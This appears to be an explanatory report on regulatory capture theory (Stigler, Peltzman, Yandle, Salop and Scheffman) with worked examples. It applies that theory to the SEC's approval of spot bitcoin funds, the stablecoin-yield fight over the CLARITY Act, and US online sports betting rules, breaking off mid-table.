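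The reply also compares light rules with a ban, when the alternative may be stricter rules for legal sellers. Suppose stricter rules halved the legal injury rate in the table's second row to 2 in 10,000, but raised prices enough to send some customers back to illegal sellers. Total injuries would still fall unless more than 375,000 of the 1.5 million legal customers switched.

To decide between the two sides, researchers would need to know how many legal customers used to buy illegally and how many are new, how often each product injures its users, and how many customers leave the legal market when its rules tighten. They could estimate the last figure by comparing states that tightened their rules with similar states that did not. To find out what established firms add, they would also need to compare legal markets that such firms entered with those that only newcomers supply.

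## The case that established firms shape rules to their own advantage

A strict safety rule can benefit the largest firm it covers if rivals find it harder to obey. Economists developed most of this argument between 1971 and 1983, largely by studying trucking, airlines and oil.

### Regulation that industries acquire

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can tax and compel people, which no firm can do. Stigler thought industries want it to use that power in four ways: to subsidize them, keep new firms out, hold back substitutes (such as margarine, for butter producers), and help them fix prices.

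A subsidy is a simple favour, but it attracts new firms that want a share. Stigler used this to explain the US quotas on imported oil, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He argued that refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every new refiner.

Many of Stigler's examples are market rules. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. But he also tested a rule with a plausible public purpose, the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as they would if they were protecting the roads. But limits were also higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. The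 three factors accounted for half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Road wear doesn't explain why Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

Stigler's theory concerns the conflict between an industry and everyone else. Within the industry, he expected politics to favour small firms, because they have more influence over a government than over a market. In 1959 the oil quotas let the smallest refineries import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. His theory is therefore weak support for the claim that large firms get the rules they want.

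### Why the industry does not get everything

Peltzman (1976) added in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* that politicians need support from customers as well as from the industry, so they divide the gains between the two.

Suppose a product costs $20 to make. Customers buy 80 million units at that price, and a million fewer for every dollar the price rises. If the government helps the industry raise the price to $30, the industry earns $700 million and customers lose $750 million. The industry's profit would be highest at $60. But raising the price from $50 to $60 would earn the industry only another $100 million, while customers would lose another $450 million. A politician who weighs the industry's gratitude against the customers' anger will therefore stop short of $60.

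If politicians treat safety rules the same way, many rules will both protect the public and favour some firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two of Peltzman's later examples: the requirement that new drugs be proven safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed rules meant to make US banks safer. Complying with either set of rules has high fixed costs, which large firms can bear more easily.

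### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators how to cut costs. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics, and that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules.

His explanation was that two different groups often want the same rule. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors. A politician can vote for the law on the Baptists' moral grounds and receive the bootleggers' money.

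Baptists and bootleggers may still want different details. Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that Baptists might also support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they want to limit competition and keep people drinking. He suggested looking for rules that prescribe a particular technology, exempt existing plants or set stricter limits for new ones. For example, most environmental groups and the eastern coal producers supported requiring scrubbers at new coal-fired power plants.

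Another of Yandle's examples is the protection of the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court decisions and new regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own, but lumber prices rose so much that its first-quarter profit went up 81 per cent, to $86.6 million. Weyerhaeuser had also hired biologists to look for owl habitat on other people's land. That suggests it wanted the restrictions, though he does not show that it caused them.

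An established firm entering a contested industry will often find people already campaigning for regulation on principle. Health campaigners, for example, may have spent years asking for product tests or advertising limits, and the firm can support the versions that suit it.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a large firm can gain by making its rivals' products more expensive to produce. The rivals then sell less or charge more, so the large firm can raise its own price immediately. It gains even if they stay in business. Economists had long worried that a large firm might cut its prices to drive smaller ones out, but that method is more expensive because the large firm sells more and so loses money faster than its rivals.

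A compulsory product standard can favor a firm that already meets it, at almost no cost to that firm. Yandle gives the example of London's weavers, who benefited from a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the same dimensions as London's.

Usually the large firm's costs rise too. It still gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost, with its output held constant. In Salop and Scheffman's model, each extra dollar that rivals must spend to make one more unit raises the price by this many dollars:

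1 ÷ (1 + e ÷ (r × f))

Here r is the rivals' share of the market, e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, and f is the percentage by which rivals increase their output in response to the same rise. If e is 0.5, f is 2 and rivals have 40 per cent of the market, the price rises by about 62 cents, so the large firm gains if the rule adds less than that to its own average cost. If rivals have only 10 per cent, the price rises by 29 cents. A firm that dominates its market has less to gain per unit because its rivals have little effect on the price.

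Salop and Scheffman cite an analysis of a US mining case in which an industry-wide wage agreement raised every firm's costs. The agreement hurt smaller firms more because they relied more on labour and less on machinery.

### When a costly rule pays

Many safety rules impose a fixed cost, like the yearly audit in the betting example. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost does not make the next unit more expensive to produce, so it helps a large firm mainly by driving rivals out or discouraging new ones.

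Suppose one large firm earns $60 million a year in operating profit, and ten small firms earn $4 million each. A new rule costs every firm $5 million a year. The small firms would now lose money, so they leave. If the large firm wins half of their combined $40 million profit, it gains $20 million, pays $5 million and is $15 million a year better off.

| Rule | What the small firms do | Change in the large firm's profit |
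|---|---|---|
| Costs each firm $5 million; large firm wins half of the small firms' profit | Leave | +$15 million |
| Costs each firm $5 million; large firm wins a tenth | Leave | −$1 million |
| Costs each firm $3 million | Stay | −$3 million |
| Costs each firm $25 million; large firm wins half | Leave | −$5 million |
| Costs the large firm $5 million; small firms exempt | Stay | −$5 million |

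If the large firm wins half of its rivals' profit, it should support the rule only if the rule costs between $4 million and $20 million. A cheaper rule leaves its rivals in business, and a more expensive one costs the large firm more than it gains from their customers. The exemption in the last row shifts the advantage to the rivals, because only the large firm pays. If a rule's cost instead rose with sales and took 10 per cent of every firm's profit, no firm would leave the market and the large firm would lose $6 million.

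The $15 million gain also depends on all ten small firms leaving. Suppose they leave one at a time, and those that remain share whatever profit the large firm does not win. After four have left, the other six earn about $5.3 million each and can afford to comply with the rule. The large firm is then only $3 million better off.

A newcomer that had grown to the same size would have the same interest in the rule, but an established firm may already meet many of the rule's requirements. If a bank enters with a compliance department that meets most of them, the rule might add only $1 million to its costs. The bank would then need to win only 2.5 per cent of the small firms' profit to cover that cost, instead of the 12.5 per cent needed to cover $5 million.

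### What would prove capture

Stigler later wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By that reasoning, the large firm's $15 million gain would itself be evidence that the rule was meant to help it. Carpenter and Moss reject this because nearly every rule benefits someone. They require evidence that the industry intended a shift in policy away from the public interest and helped cause it. This requires an account of the public interest specific enough that it could be proved wrong. They also reserve the word "capture" for consistent or repeated influence, so a single favour does not qualify.

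In the example, a researcher would first have to estimate how much harm the $5 million audits prevent. If a cheaper rule would have protected customers equally well, the researcher would then have to show that the regulator had been moving towards that rule and changed course. Finally, the researcher would need evidence that the large firm had asked for the expensive version beforehand and that its request affected the decision.

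Some well-known claims of capture lack one of these pieces. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have often quoted the letter, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney expected. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and many writers assumed that existing stations had arranged this to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014), report that a later study found no evidence of improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

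Even documents showing that firms intended to shut out rivals do not prove that they did. In Scheffman and Higgins's *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman recalls working on a US antitrust case against eight large oil companies. Their files were full of concern about independent petrol sellers and contained hints of plans to shut them out. But the independents were gaining market share, partly because the large companies were selling them more petrol.

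Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is the case that comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they think it is hard to prove that the airlines caused the policy. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture. Companies rarely write down that they want a rule because it will hurt competitors, so failing to meet the standard is weak evidence that a firm had no influence.

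### Weak and strong capture

A rule that favours a large firm may still be worth having. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing it.

Suppose a safety rule prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million to obey and enforce, for a net benefit of $60 million. A large firm then persuades the regulator to add a requirement that protects nobody, drives out competitors, and costs the public $20 million a year. This is weak capture, because the rule still has a net benefit of $40 million. If the requirement cost $70 million instead, the capture would be strong, because the public would be $10 million a year worse off than with no rule.

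In the weak case, the public would lose $40 million if the whole rule were repealed but gain $20 million if only the added requirement were removed. Capture can be weak even when a regulator writes a rule entirely to please a company, as long as the rule leaves the public better off than no rule would. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, though the case studies behind this view are mostly of US agencies.

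### Politicians who threaten firms

In the theory so far, firms seek favours from politicians, but politicians can also demand money from firms. McChesney (2002), in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined*, calls this "rent extraction". If Congress considers a tax of $1 on a six-pack of beer, brewers will pay to stop it, up to the amount the tax would cost them. Politicians can therefore profit by proposing a law that would harm firms and then dropping it. McChesney reports that politicians call such proposals "milker bills" and "juice bills", among other names.

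In the worked example, a legislator who proposed the $5 million rule could raise money from both sides. The large firm would pay up to $15 million for the rule to pass, while the ten small firms together would pay up to $40 million to stop it. The small firms could outbid the large one, but they would have to organise first. McChesney describes something similar in Congress, where product liability bills drew contributions from manufacturers and trial lawyers for years without passing.

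Extortion is hard to tell from an honest proposal that failed. Members of Congress received large sums of money in 1993 after the Clintons threatened to impose price controls on health care, and the controls never became law. McChesney counts this as rent extraction, but the same events would have occurred if the Clintons had sincerely wanted price controls and the industry had paid to defeat them. He also cites statistical studies of bills that legislators proposed and then withdrew, which found effects even though no law passed.

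Firms that get the rules they want can still lose them. Holcombe, in *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* (2022), argues that a protected firm comes to depend on the politicians who can remove its protection, so it has to keep supporting them. Florida let Disney largely govern its own theme park land from 1967, but the legislature moved to end the arrangement in 2022 after Disney opposed one of the legislature's bills. Holcombe also blames the end of airline regulation in 1978 for the failure of Pan American, TWA and others. That link is weaker, since TWA kept flying until 2001.

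If McChesney and Holcombe are right, a company's lobbying and donations do not show that it wanted the resulting rule, because it may have been paying to avoid something worse.

### Large firms that oppose the rules

Large firms often fight even rules that would burden their smaller rivals more. Moss and Carpenter think business pressure to weaken regulation is now considerably more common than pressure to extend it. Health, safety and environmental rules have multiplied since Stigler wrote, and many apply across industries. Moss and Carpenter add that firms can unite more easily behind a demand for lower costs than behind a barrier that would help some of them and hurt others.

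Some of this opposition fits the theory. In the worked example, the large firm opposes four of the five rules in the table. But a theory that can explain both support and opposition is hard to test after the fact. A fair test would be to estimate what a rule will cost each firm and where the customers of firms that close will go, then use those estimates to predict the large firm's position before it announces one.

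Large firms do not always get what they want. *State Agency Discretion and Entrepreneurship in Regulated Markets* (2020), which the LSE Business Review summarises, examined US licences for new hydroelectric plants from 1978 to 2014. Where agencies had more freedom to interpret the law, new ventures were 48 per cent more likely than incumbents to get a licence, and got it 22.5 per cent sooner. Financial lobbying by incumbents was also 28 per cent less effective. The proposed explanation is that elected politicians listen to incumbents' lobbyists more than agency staff do. But states may give agencies more freedom for reasons that also help new ventures, such as wanting more competition. Licensing rules also govern market entry, so the results may not apply to safety rules, where a regulator may need technical information that only the largest firms have.

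## Crypto funds: whether BlackRock's entry changed the rules

BlackRock's bitcoin fund is a fairly direct test of whether an established firm can change a regulator's mind. The SEC had refused every such fund before BlackRock applied in June 2023, and seven months later it approved eleven on the same day. In between, however, it lost a lawsuit that a newcomer, Grayscale Investments, had filed a year before BlackRock applied.

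### The surveillance test

A spot bitcoin fund holds bitcoin itself rather than futures contracts, which are agreements to trade bitcoin later at a price fixed now. Investors can buy shares in the fund through an ordinary brokerage account, without using a crypto exchange or looking after the digital keys that control the coins.

The share price stays close to the value of the bitcoin because large trading firms, known as authorised participants, can create and redeem shares. If a share represents $50 of bitcoin but sells for $51, a participant can pay the fund $50 for a new share and sell it for $51. The extra supply pushes the price back down. When shares are too cheap, participants buy them and redeem them with the fund for the value of the bitcoin. Grayscale ran a bitcoin trust without this mechanism, and the law firm Katten notes that its shares typically traded well below the price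 of bitcoin, at its investors' expense.

To list a fund of this kind, a stock exchange had to ask the SEC to approve a change to the exchange's rules. The law requires those rules to be designed to "prevent fraudulent and manipulative acts and practices". Bitcoin is a concern because its price comes from many trading platforms around the world, some barely supervised. A trader who owned fund shares could push up the price on one of those platforms, for instance by secretly buying from himself at rising prices, then sell the shares before the price fell back.

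One way for an exchange to meet the requirement was to sign a surveillance-sharing agreement, under which another market hands over its trading records when something looks wrong. The SEC (2024) explained in its approval order that the other market had to be regulated and "of significant size". Since 2018 the agency had interpreted that phrase as setting two conditions: anyone trying to manipulate the fund would probably have to trade on that market too, and trading in the fund's shares must be unlikely to become the main influence on that market's prices. Without the second condition, the fund could distort the prices that were supposed to reveal manipulation.

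Applicants usually proposed the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), a federally regulated exchange where bitcoin futures trade. The SEC repeatedly found that they had not shown that the CME was of significant size. This size test was a market rule with a safety purpose. The SEC issued its last refusal, to the fund manager VanEck, in March 2023.

### From Grayscale's lawsuit to eleven approvals

In October 2021 the exchange NYSE Arca asked the SEC for permission to list shares of Grayscale's trust. While that request was pending, the SEC approved two funds that held bitcoin futures (Tonkovic, 2023). It rejected the request in June 2022, and Grayscale sued the same month. According to Blockworks' *Court grants Grayscale’s petition for review in bitcoin ETF case against SEC*, the company argued that it was arbitrary to allow funds that held bitcoin futures but forbid funds that held bitcoin.

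Nasdaq filed BlackRock's application a year later, with an additional safeguard. Besides relying on the CME, Nasdaq expected to sign a surveillance agreement with Coinbase, a large US crypto exchange. Coinbase handles trades in bitcoin itself, which the CME does not monitor. Within weeks, the exchange Cboe BZX had added the same term to its proposals for rival funds, including those from Fidelity, Invesco and VanEck.

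Several people who wrote to the SEC doubted that the Coinbase agreements would add much. These critics, including the campaign group Better Markets, objected that Coinbase handled a small part of the world's bitcoin trading, that neither the SEC nor the futures regulator had registered it, and that relying on one platform created a single point of failure. Grayscale's lawyers argued instead, in July 2023, that the agency had no power to require such an agreement.

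On 29 August 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for Grayscale. The three judges unanimously set aside the SEC's 2022 refusal because the agency had not treated similar products alike (Ropes & Gray, 2023). The ruling was narrow. Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC* (2023) points out that the judges left the significant-size test untouched. They objected to the SEC's failure to explain why CME surveillance was good enough for a futures fund but not for Grayscale's.

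The SEC did not appeal. On 10 January 2024 it approved all eleven pending proposals by three votes to two. Its chair, Gensler, cast the deciding vote, joining two commissioners who had long favoured approval.

### BlackRock's reputation or Grayscale's lawsuit

The argument that BlackRock's entry changed the rules rests on its standing and its timing. BlackRock was the world's largest asset manager, and Bloomberg's fund analysts had counted only one refusal among its more than 570 applications for exchange-traded funds. The SEC had rejected VanEck's spot bitcoin fund three months before BlackRock applied, and it never rejected another.

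But a company that applies only when it expects to win will also have an excellent record. In March 2023, three months before BlackRock filed, the appeals judges in Grayscale's case against the SEC had questioned the agency's lawyer sceptically at a public hearing. BlackRock may well have applied because it thought Grayscale would win.

The approval order gives stronger evidence. If BlackRock's offer had persuaded the SEC, the Coinbase agreement ought to have mattered, since it was the main new protection in the application. But Nasdaq and Cboe BZX removed it from their final filings, so the one extra safeguard that BlackRock's entry brought into the applications was gone before any fund went on sale. The SEC wrote in a footnote that the agreements were "not a basis for approval". It also approved three funds from NYSE Arca, including Grayscale's, on the same reasoning as the other eight.

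The SEC approved the funds on 10 January 2024, its legal deadline for deciding on a fund from ARK and 21Shares, which had applied in April 2023, before BlackRock. BlackRock's deadline was in March, so the approval date isn't evidence that BlackRock's entry changed the outcome either.

Gensler attributed the approval to the court. He had an obvious reason to prefer that account, because a regulator would rather say it obeyed judges than admit it gave way to a powerful company. But his vote is consistent with that account, since he had presided over the earlier refusals and was still openly hostile to bitcoin on the day of the approval.

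BlackRock's entry could have influenced the SEC in the months after the ruling. The agency could still look for a better reason to refuse, or reconsider the futures funds. Dechert's *D.C. Circuit Finds SEC Acted “Arbitrarily and Capriciously”* (2023) described both options as difficult. By then a new refusal would have meant rejecting BlackRock, Fidelity, Invesco and Franklin Templeton as well as the crypto companies, and would probably have led to more lawsuits from firms that could afford them. Internal SEC records from that autumn might show how much this influenced the agency. Without them, it is reasonable to conclude that Grayscale's lawsuit would probably have led to approval even if BlackRock had stayed out, while it is much less clear that BlackRock would have succeeded without the lawsuit.

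The approvals did little to favour BlackRock. The SEC approved the funds together, so no sponsor got a head start. BlackRock's fund still overtook Grayscale's within five months, but it charged 0.25 per cent a year to Grayscale's 1.5 per cent and had far better access to financial advisers.

### What the correlations show

The SEC never decided that the CME was of significant size. It relied on an alternative that had been in its test since 2018, under which an exchange could show that "other means" of preventing manipulation were sufficient. The argument has three steps:

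1. Prices on the CME's bitcoin futures market move closely with prices on the spot market.
2. Fraud or manipulation that moves the spot price would therefore probably move the futures price too.
3. The CME watches its futures market and shares information with the stock exchanges, so its surveillance can help to catch the manipulation.

For the first step, the SEC began with an analysis in ARK's filing. ARK had compared price changes from January 2021 to February 2023 and reported correlations of at least 92 per cent for hourly changes and 78 per cent for minute-by-minute changes. (A correlation of 100 per cent means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and zero means no such relationship.) The SEC found the analysis incomplete because ARK had not given separate figures for the CME or checked whether the relationship held throughout the period.

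The agency therefore ran its own test, using prices from the CME and two crypto exchanges, Coinbase and Kraken, from 1 March 2021 to 20 October 2023. It calculated the correlations for the whole period and for every three-month stretch within it. The table shows the lower of the Coinbase and Kraken results. The last column is the square of the full-period correlation, a standard measure of how much of the variation in one series is explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.

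| Interval between prices | Whole period | Weakest three months | Variation in common, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 98.4% | 95.0% | 97% |
| Five minutes | 94.2% | 84.0% | 89% |
| One minute | 76.9% | 67.9% | 59% |

The SEC was right to use price changes rather than price levels. In 2022 Coinbase had sent it a correlation of 99.9 per cent, apparently based on four months of daily price levels. Two prices that both drift upwards will look closely related even if their daily changes do not match. Suppose one price goes from $100 to $110, $115 and $125, while another goes from $100 to $105, $115 and $120. The levels have a correlation of about 96 per cent. But the daily rises are $10, $5 and $10 for the first and $5, $10 and $5 for the second, and these have a correlation of minus 100 per cent because whenever one price has a large rise, the other has a small one.

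The hourly figures are good evidence that a large, lasting distortion on Coinbase or Kraken would reach the CME, because traders who saw a price gap would buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one until it closed. The figures are less reassuring about brief manipulation, because in the weakest three months, less than half of the minute-by-minute variation was common to both markets. Part of that mismatch may be harmless, since the SEC used the last trade in each minute, and the last trades on two markets rarely happen at the same instant.

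A correlation is not enough to establish the second step. Nearly all the price changes in the sample came from ordinary trading, so the results mostly describe how the markets behave when nobody is manipulating them. Ten manipulated hours in a sample of many thousands would hardly alter the correlation unless the price swings were enormous. To test the step directly, researchers would need to check whether CME prices moved during known cases of manipulation. The SEC also cautioned that a correlation does not show that one price causes the other or moves first.

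Coverage is another weakness. The SEC checked only two crypto exchanges, both based in the United States, although much of the trading that worried its critics took place abroad. The CME's bitcoin futures also did not trade at weekends in those years, while bitcoin did. (The funds' shares don't trade at weekends either, which limits what a manipulator could gain.)

Even if the CME notices a strange price, it may not be able to identify who caused it, because its records cover only its own traders. Under the significant-size test, a manipulator would probably have had to trade on the CME and so would have appeared in those records. In 2024 the SEC applied a less demanding standard, under which it was enough for the manipulation to affect the CME's price, although it did so through an exception that already existed. The SEC replied to such objections that the law requires only rules designed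 to detect and deter manipulation, not a market that nobody can manipulate.

### What happened to the safeguards

Besides surveillance, the funds had to accept conditions that the SEC already applied to funds holding metals such as gold and palladium. They had to publish an estimate of the value of their holdings every 15 seconds during trading hours. The stock exchanges had to halt trading in certain conditions and begin delisting any fund that broke its listing terms. Brokers who recommended the shares to ordinary customers had to have reason to believe the recommendation was in the customer's interest. This supports the idea that established firms bring their old industry's rules with them, although the rules depended on the type of product and applied equally to Grayscale and BlackRock.

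The SEC was less strict about how the funds stored their bitcoin. Some commenters wanted each fund to publish the addresses of its digital wallets so anyone could check that the coins existed. The agency acknowledged the risks of custody but left them to existing law.

One condition specific to crypto was that authorised participants could create and redeem shares only for cash, so the fund itself had to buy and sell the bitcoin. Metal funds commonly let participants deliver the metal. The cash rule kept brokers from handling bitcoin and made it easier for a fund to know where its coins came from, but it added trading costs. BlackRock pressed the SEC in November 2023 to allow "in-kind" creation, in which participants deliver bitcoin, but accepted the cash rule the following month.

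The SEC relaxed this condition in July 2025, when it allowed in-kind creation and redemption for crypto funds. In September 2025 it also stopped reviewing most new funds one by one. It approved generic listing standards, under which an exchange can list a fund without a separate SEC order if the asset meets any one of three conditions:

- The asset trades on a market that belongs to the Intermarket Surveillance Group, through which exchanges share information.
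- Futures on the asset have traded for at least six months on a regulated US futures exchange that has a surveillance-sharing agreement with the stock exchange.
- A fund already listed on a US stock exchange has at least 40 per cent of its value in the asset.

| Safeguard | January 2024 | After September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Agreement with the CME, plus evidence that prices move together | Any one of the three conditions |
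| Creating shares | Cash only | Cash or crypto |
| SEC review | Separate decision on each proposal | None for funds that meet the standards |
| Brokers' duties to customers | Apply | Apply |

The largest change is in the first row. For bitcoin, the SEC examined more than two and a half years of prices before accepting that CME surveillance would help. For a newer crypto-asset, six months of futures trading is now enough, and nobody has to show that the futures price follows the spot price. A less widely traded asset is usually easier to manipulate, so the SEC dropped the requirement for this evidence where it was probably most useful. On the other hand, the standards are public and the same for every sponsor. They also cut the time and legal expense of an application, which helps small sponsors more than BlackRock. The first funds holding the crypto-assets Solana, Litecoin and Hedera began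 trading within six weeks. Since then, most funds have only had to meet the standards, and only those that fall outside them have needed an SEC order.

The history of the cash rule suggests that the change of administration did more to loosen it than BlackRock's entry did. BlackRock asked for in-kind creation in 2023, when Gensler led the SEC, and failed. Nasdaq made the same request on BlackRock's behalf in January 2025, days after President Trump took office and Gensler left, and it succeeded.

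The comparison isn't perfect, because by 2025 the funds had also traded for a year and a half without a known failure, which could have reassured even a cautious regulator. Their millions of new investors may have made crypto harder to restrict. But the new administration had its own reasons to favour the industry. Long (2026) reported for Reuters that Trump had courted crypto money during the campaign and that his family had profited from its own token. Entry by asset managers may have contributed to the relaxation, but the timing can be explained without it.

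### The CLARITY Act and stablecoin yield

Much of the industry wants a statute because the SEC can change its rules again under a future president. Under the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) would supervise bitcoin and similar assets, while the SEC would keep those that count as securities (FinTech Weekly, 2026). The House passed the bill in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, but banks opposed it in the Senate.

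The banks' complaint was about stablecoins, crypto-assets designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers take in dollars and hold safe assets, such as short-term government debt, in reserve. The GENIUS Act of 2025 barred issuers from paying interest to holders. But according to Stablecoin Insider's *CLARITY Act Cloture* (2026), the act left room for affiliates and crypto exchanges to pay "rewards" instead. The American Bankers Association wanted the CLARITY Act to close this gap, which *Senate adjourns with no vote on Clarity Act* (2026), an article in the association's own ABA Banking Journal, called a loophole.

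There is a safety argument for doing so. Banks lend out much of what customers deposit. If customers moved their savings into stablecoins that paid interest, banks might have less to lend, and a sudden rush of withdrawals could endanger a weak bank. Stablecoins also lack federal deposit insurance, and a reward that looks like bank interest may lead people to assume their money is insured.

Banks also have a clear competitive reason to support a ban on stablecoin rewards. Suppose a bank pays 0.5 per cent on $1 billion of deposits, and a crypto exchange attracts those customers by paying 4 per cent in rewards. If the bank has to borrow the money elsewhere at 4 per cent, its costs rise by $35 million a year. A ban would save the bank that money and cost it nothing, because it doesn't pay rewards on stablecoins. The ban would therefore very strongly favour banks over crypto exchanges. Coinbase,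 which twice rejected drafts of the bill over limits on rewards, argued that the limits gave banks an unfair advantage.

The strength of the safety argument depends partly on where the money goes. When a stablecoin issuer uses a customer's dollars to buy government debt, the seller of that debt receives the dollars and will often put them in a bank. Total deposits may then fall by much less than the banks fear. But the money may return to a different bank, as one large uninsured deposit instead of thousands of small insured ones, so small banks that depend on local savers could still lose deposits. Comparing lending by banks whose customers bought many stablecoins with lending by similar banks whose customers bought few would help settle this.

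The incumbent in Callander and Li's model opposes good rival products as well as harmful ones, and the banks are in much the same position. Their warnings may be correct, but the fact that banks are making them is weak evidence of that.

In May 2026 Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, negotiated a compromise that allowed rewards for using stablecoins but restricted rewards for simply holding them, which resemble bank interest. Banks still objected, and Long reported that just before the committee vote, the American Bankers Association asked its members' chief executives to press senators for tighter wording. The banks may have wanted to limit competition, but they may also have reasonably feared that exchanges would relabel interest as a reward for activity. The Senate Banking Committee advanced the bill on 14 May by 15 votes to 9.

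Other disputes then overtook this one. Democrats wanted to stop federal officials from profiting from crypto, a demand aimed largely at Trump. Williams (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans release latest crypto bill language* that the draft Republicans published in July had weaker ethics terms than Democrats wanted and wording on yield that the banks had already rejected. Fortune (2026) added that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had told his party to campaign on alleged corruption around Trump, which gave Democratic senators another reason to withhold support.

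On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted on whether to take up the bill. The motion needed 60 votes and failed 49 to 50. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least four of them did not vote for it, and CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that a handful joined the Democrats in opposing it. The result is poor evidence of the banks' power. The law firm Steptoe names both the rewards and the ethics provisions as main causes of the earlier delay, and Democrats would have had little reason to drop their ethics demands weeks before an election even if the banks had been satisfied.

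The banks also did not get the restrictions on rewards that they had asked Congress for. The bill's failure left the gap in the 2025 law unchanged. Williams (2026), in *What comes next for banks in a post-CLARITY Congress*, judged that the vote had probably ended the bill's chances in this Congress and that the next version could both help and hurt the banks.

Banks and crypto exchanges have since turned to the SEC and the CFTC for the answers that Congress had not given, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). The CFTC had planned to go ahead with its own crypto rules whether or not the bill passed. Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of the bill's main Republican supporters, was still making the case for it in mid-November. If the Senate does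 not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and its supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

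## Sports betting: which safety rules were adopted and which were not

Sports betting gives us more to compare than the bitcoin funds did. The SEC decided on all eleven funds at once, whereas by June 2024, 30 states and the District of Columbia each had their own rules for online betting.

Most of these rules followed a May 2018 Supreme Court ruling, *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*. The court struck down a 1992 federal law that had kept most states from legalising sports betting. New Jersey had fought for years to overturn the law. The college sports association and the four largest professional leagues opposed the state, arguing that legal betting would threaten the integrity of their games.

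### Who entered after 2018

The leagues soon changed sides. The National Basketball Association made MGM Resorts its betting partner in July 2018, and the National Football League (NFL) signed Caesars, DraftKings and FanDuel in 2021. Some leagues also asked legislatures for a share of every bet, which they called an integrity fee. No state agreed, but several made sportsbooks (companies that take bets on sport) buy official league data for certain bets. Official data may prevent disputes over results, but the requirement also guarantees the leagues buyers for their data.

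Casino companies such as MGM and Caesars, which already took bets in Nevada, expanded into the states that had newly legalized sports betting. Disney licensed the name of its sports network, ESPN, to the casino company Penn Entertainment, which launched ESPN Bet in November 2023. The partnership ended two years later, and ESPN began promoting DraftKings instead.

DraftKings and FanDuel, rather than any of these companies, came to lead the market. Both started in daily fantasy sports, where customers pick imaginary teams of real players and win money if those players do well, so they already had apps and customers when betting became legal. According to Campaign for Accountability's *Advocating for Addiction*, published in April 2025, the two companies together took about 75 per cent of the money Americans wagered with sportsbooks, while BetMGM, Caesars and ESPN Bet took between 2 and 11 per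 cent each. FanDuel is only partly a newcomer, though, because the older Irish betting group Flutter has controlled it since 2018.

Arguments about the reputation casino companies bring from their older business therefore apply to a fairly small part of this market, while arguments about size apply mainly to DraftKings and FanDuel.

The timing also limits what we can learn from the case. The leagues entered because the law had changed. Casino companies may have helped change it, since their trade body, the American Gaming Association, had campaigned to end the federal ban. But most states wrote their betting rules when they let everyone in, so there is no earlier period with only newcomers to compare.

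### What the rulebooks contain

The most detailed comparison is the National Council on Problem Gambling's *U.S. States' Online Sports Betting Regulations* (2024). The council, a charity that runs a national helpline, recommends 82 protections. It hired the research firm Vixio to check which of them appeared in each jurisdiction's published laws and regulations.

Connecticut, New Jersey and Virginia had the most, with 49 of the 82 each. Eleven jurisdictions had at least 40, nine had 25 to 39, and the remaining eleven had 10 to 24. The average was 32.

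Nevada and New Jersey both had large casino industries long before 2018, but New Jersey tied for the highest score and Nevada was in the lowest group. A strong casino industry evidently does not push every state's written rules in the same direction.

The standards look different when we sort them by what they cost an operator.

| Standard | Main cost to the operator | Jurisdictions that require it |
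|---|---|---|
| Age check when a customer registers | A small sum per customer | Nearly all |
| Self-exclusion, which lets customers ban themselves | Business from people who ask to leave | Nearly all |
| Deposit limits that customers may set if they wish | Business from the customers who use them | A large majority |
| No deposits by credit card | Some deposits from people short of cash | 6 |
| Monitoring for signs of problem gambling | Staff, and business from some heavy losers | 5 |
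| No promotions while a customer is withdrawing money | Bets that the customer would have placed with it | 5 |
| No cancelling of a withdrawal in order to bet the money | The same | 0 |
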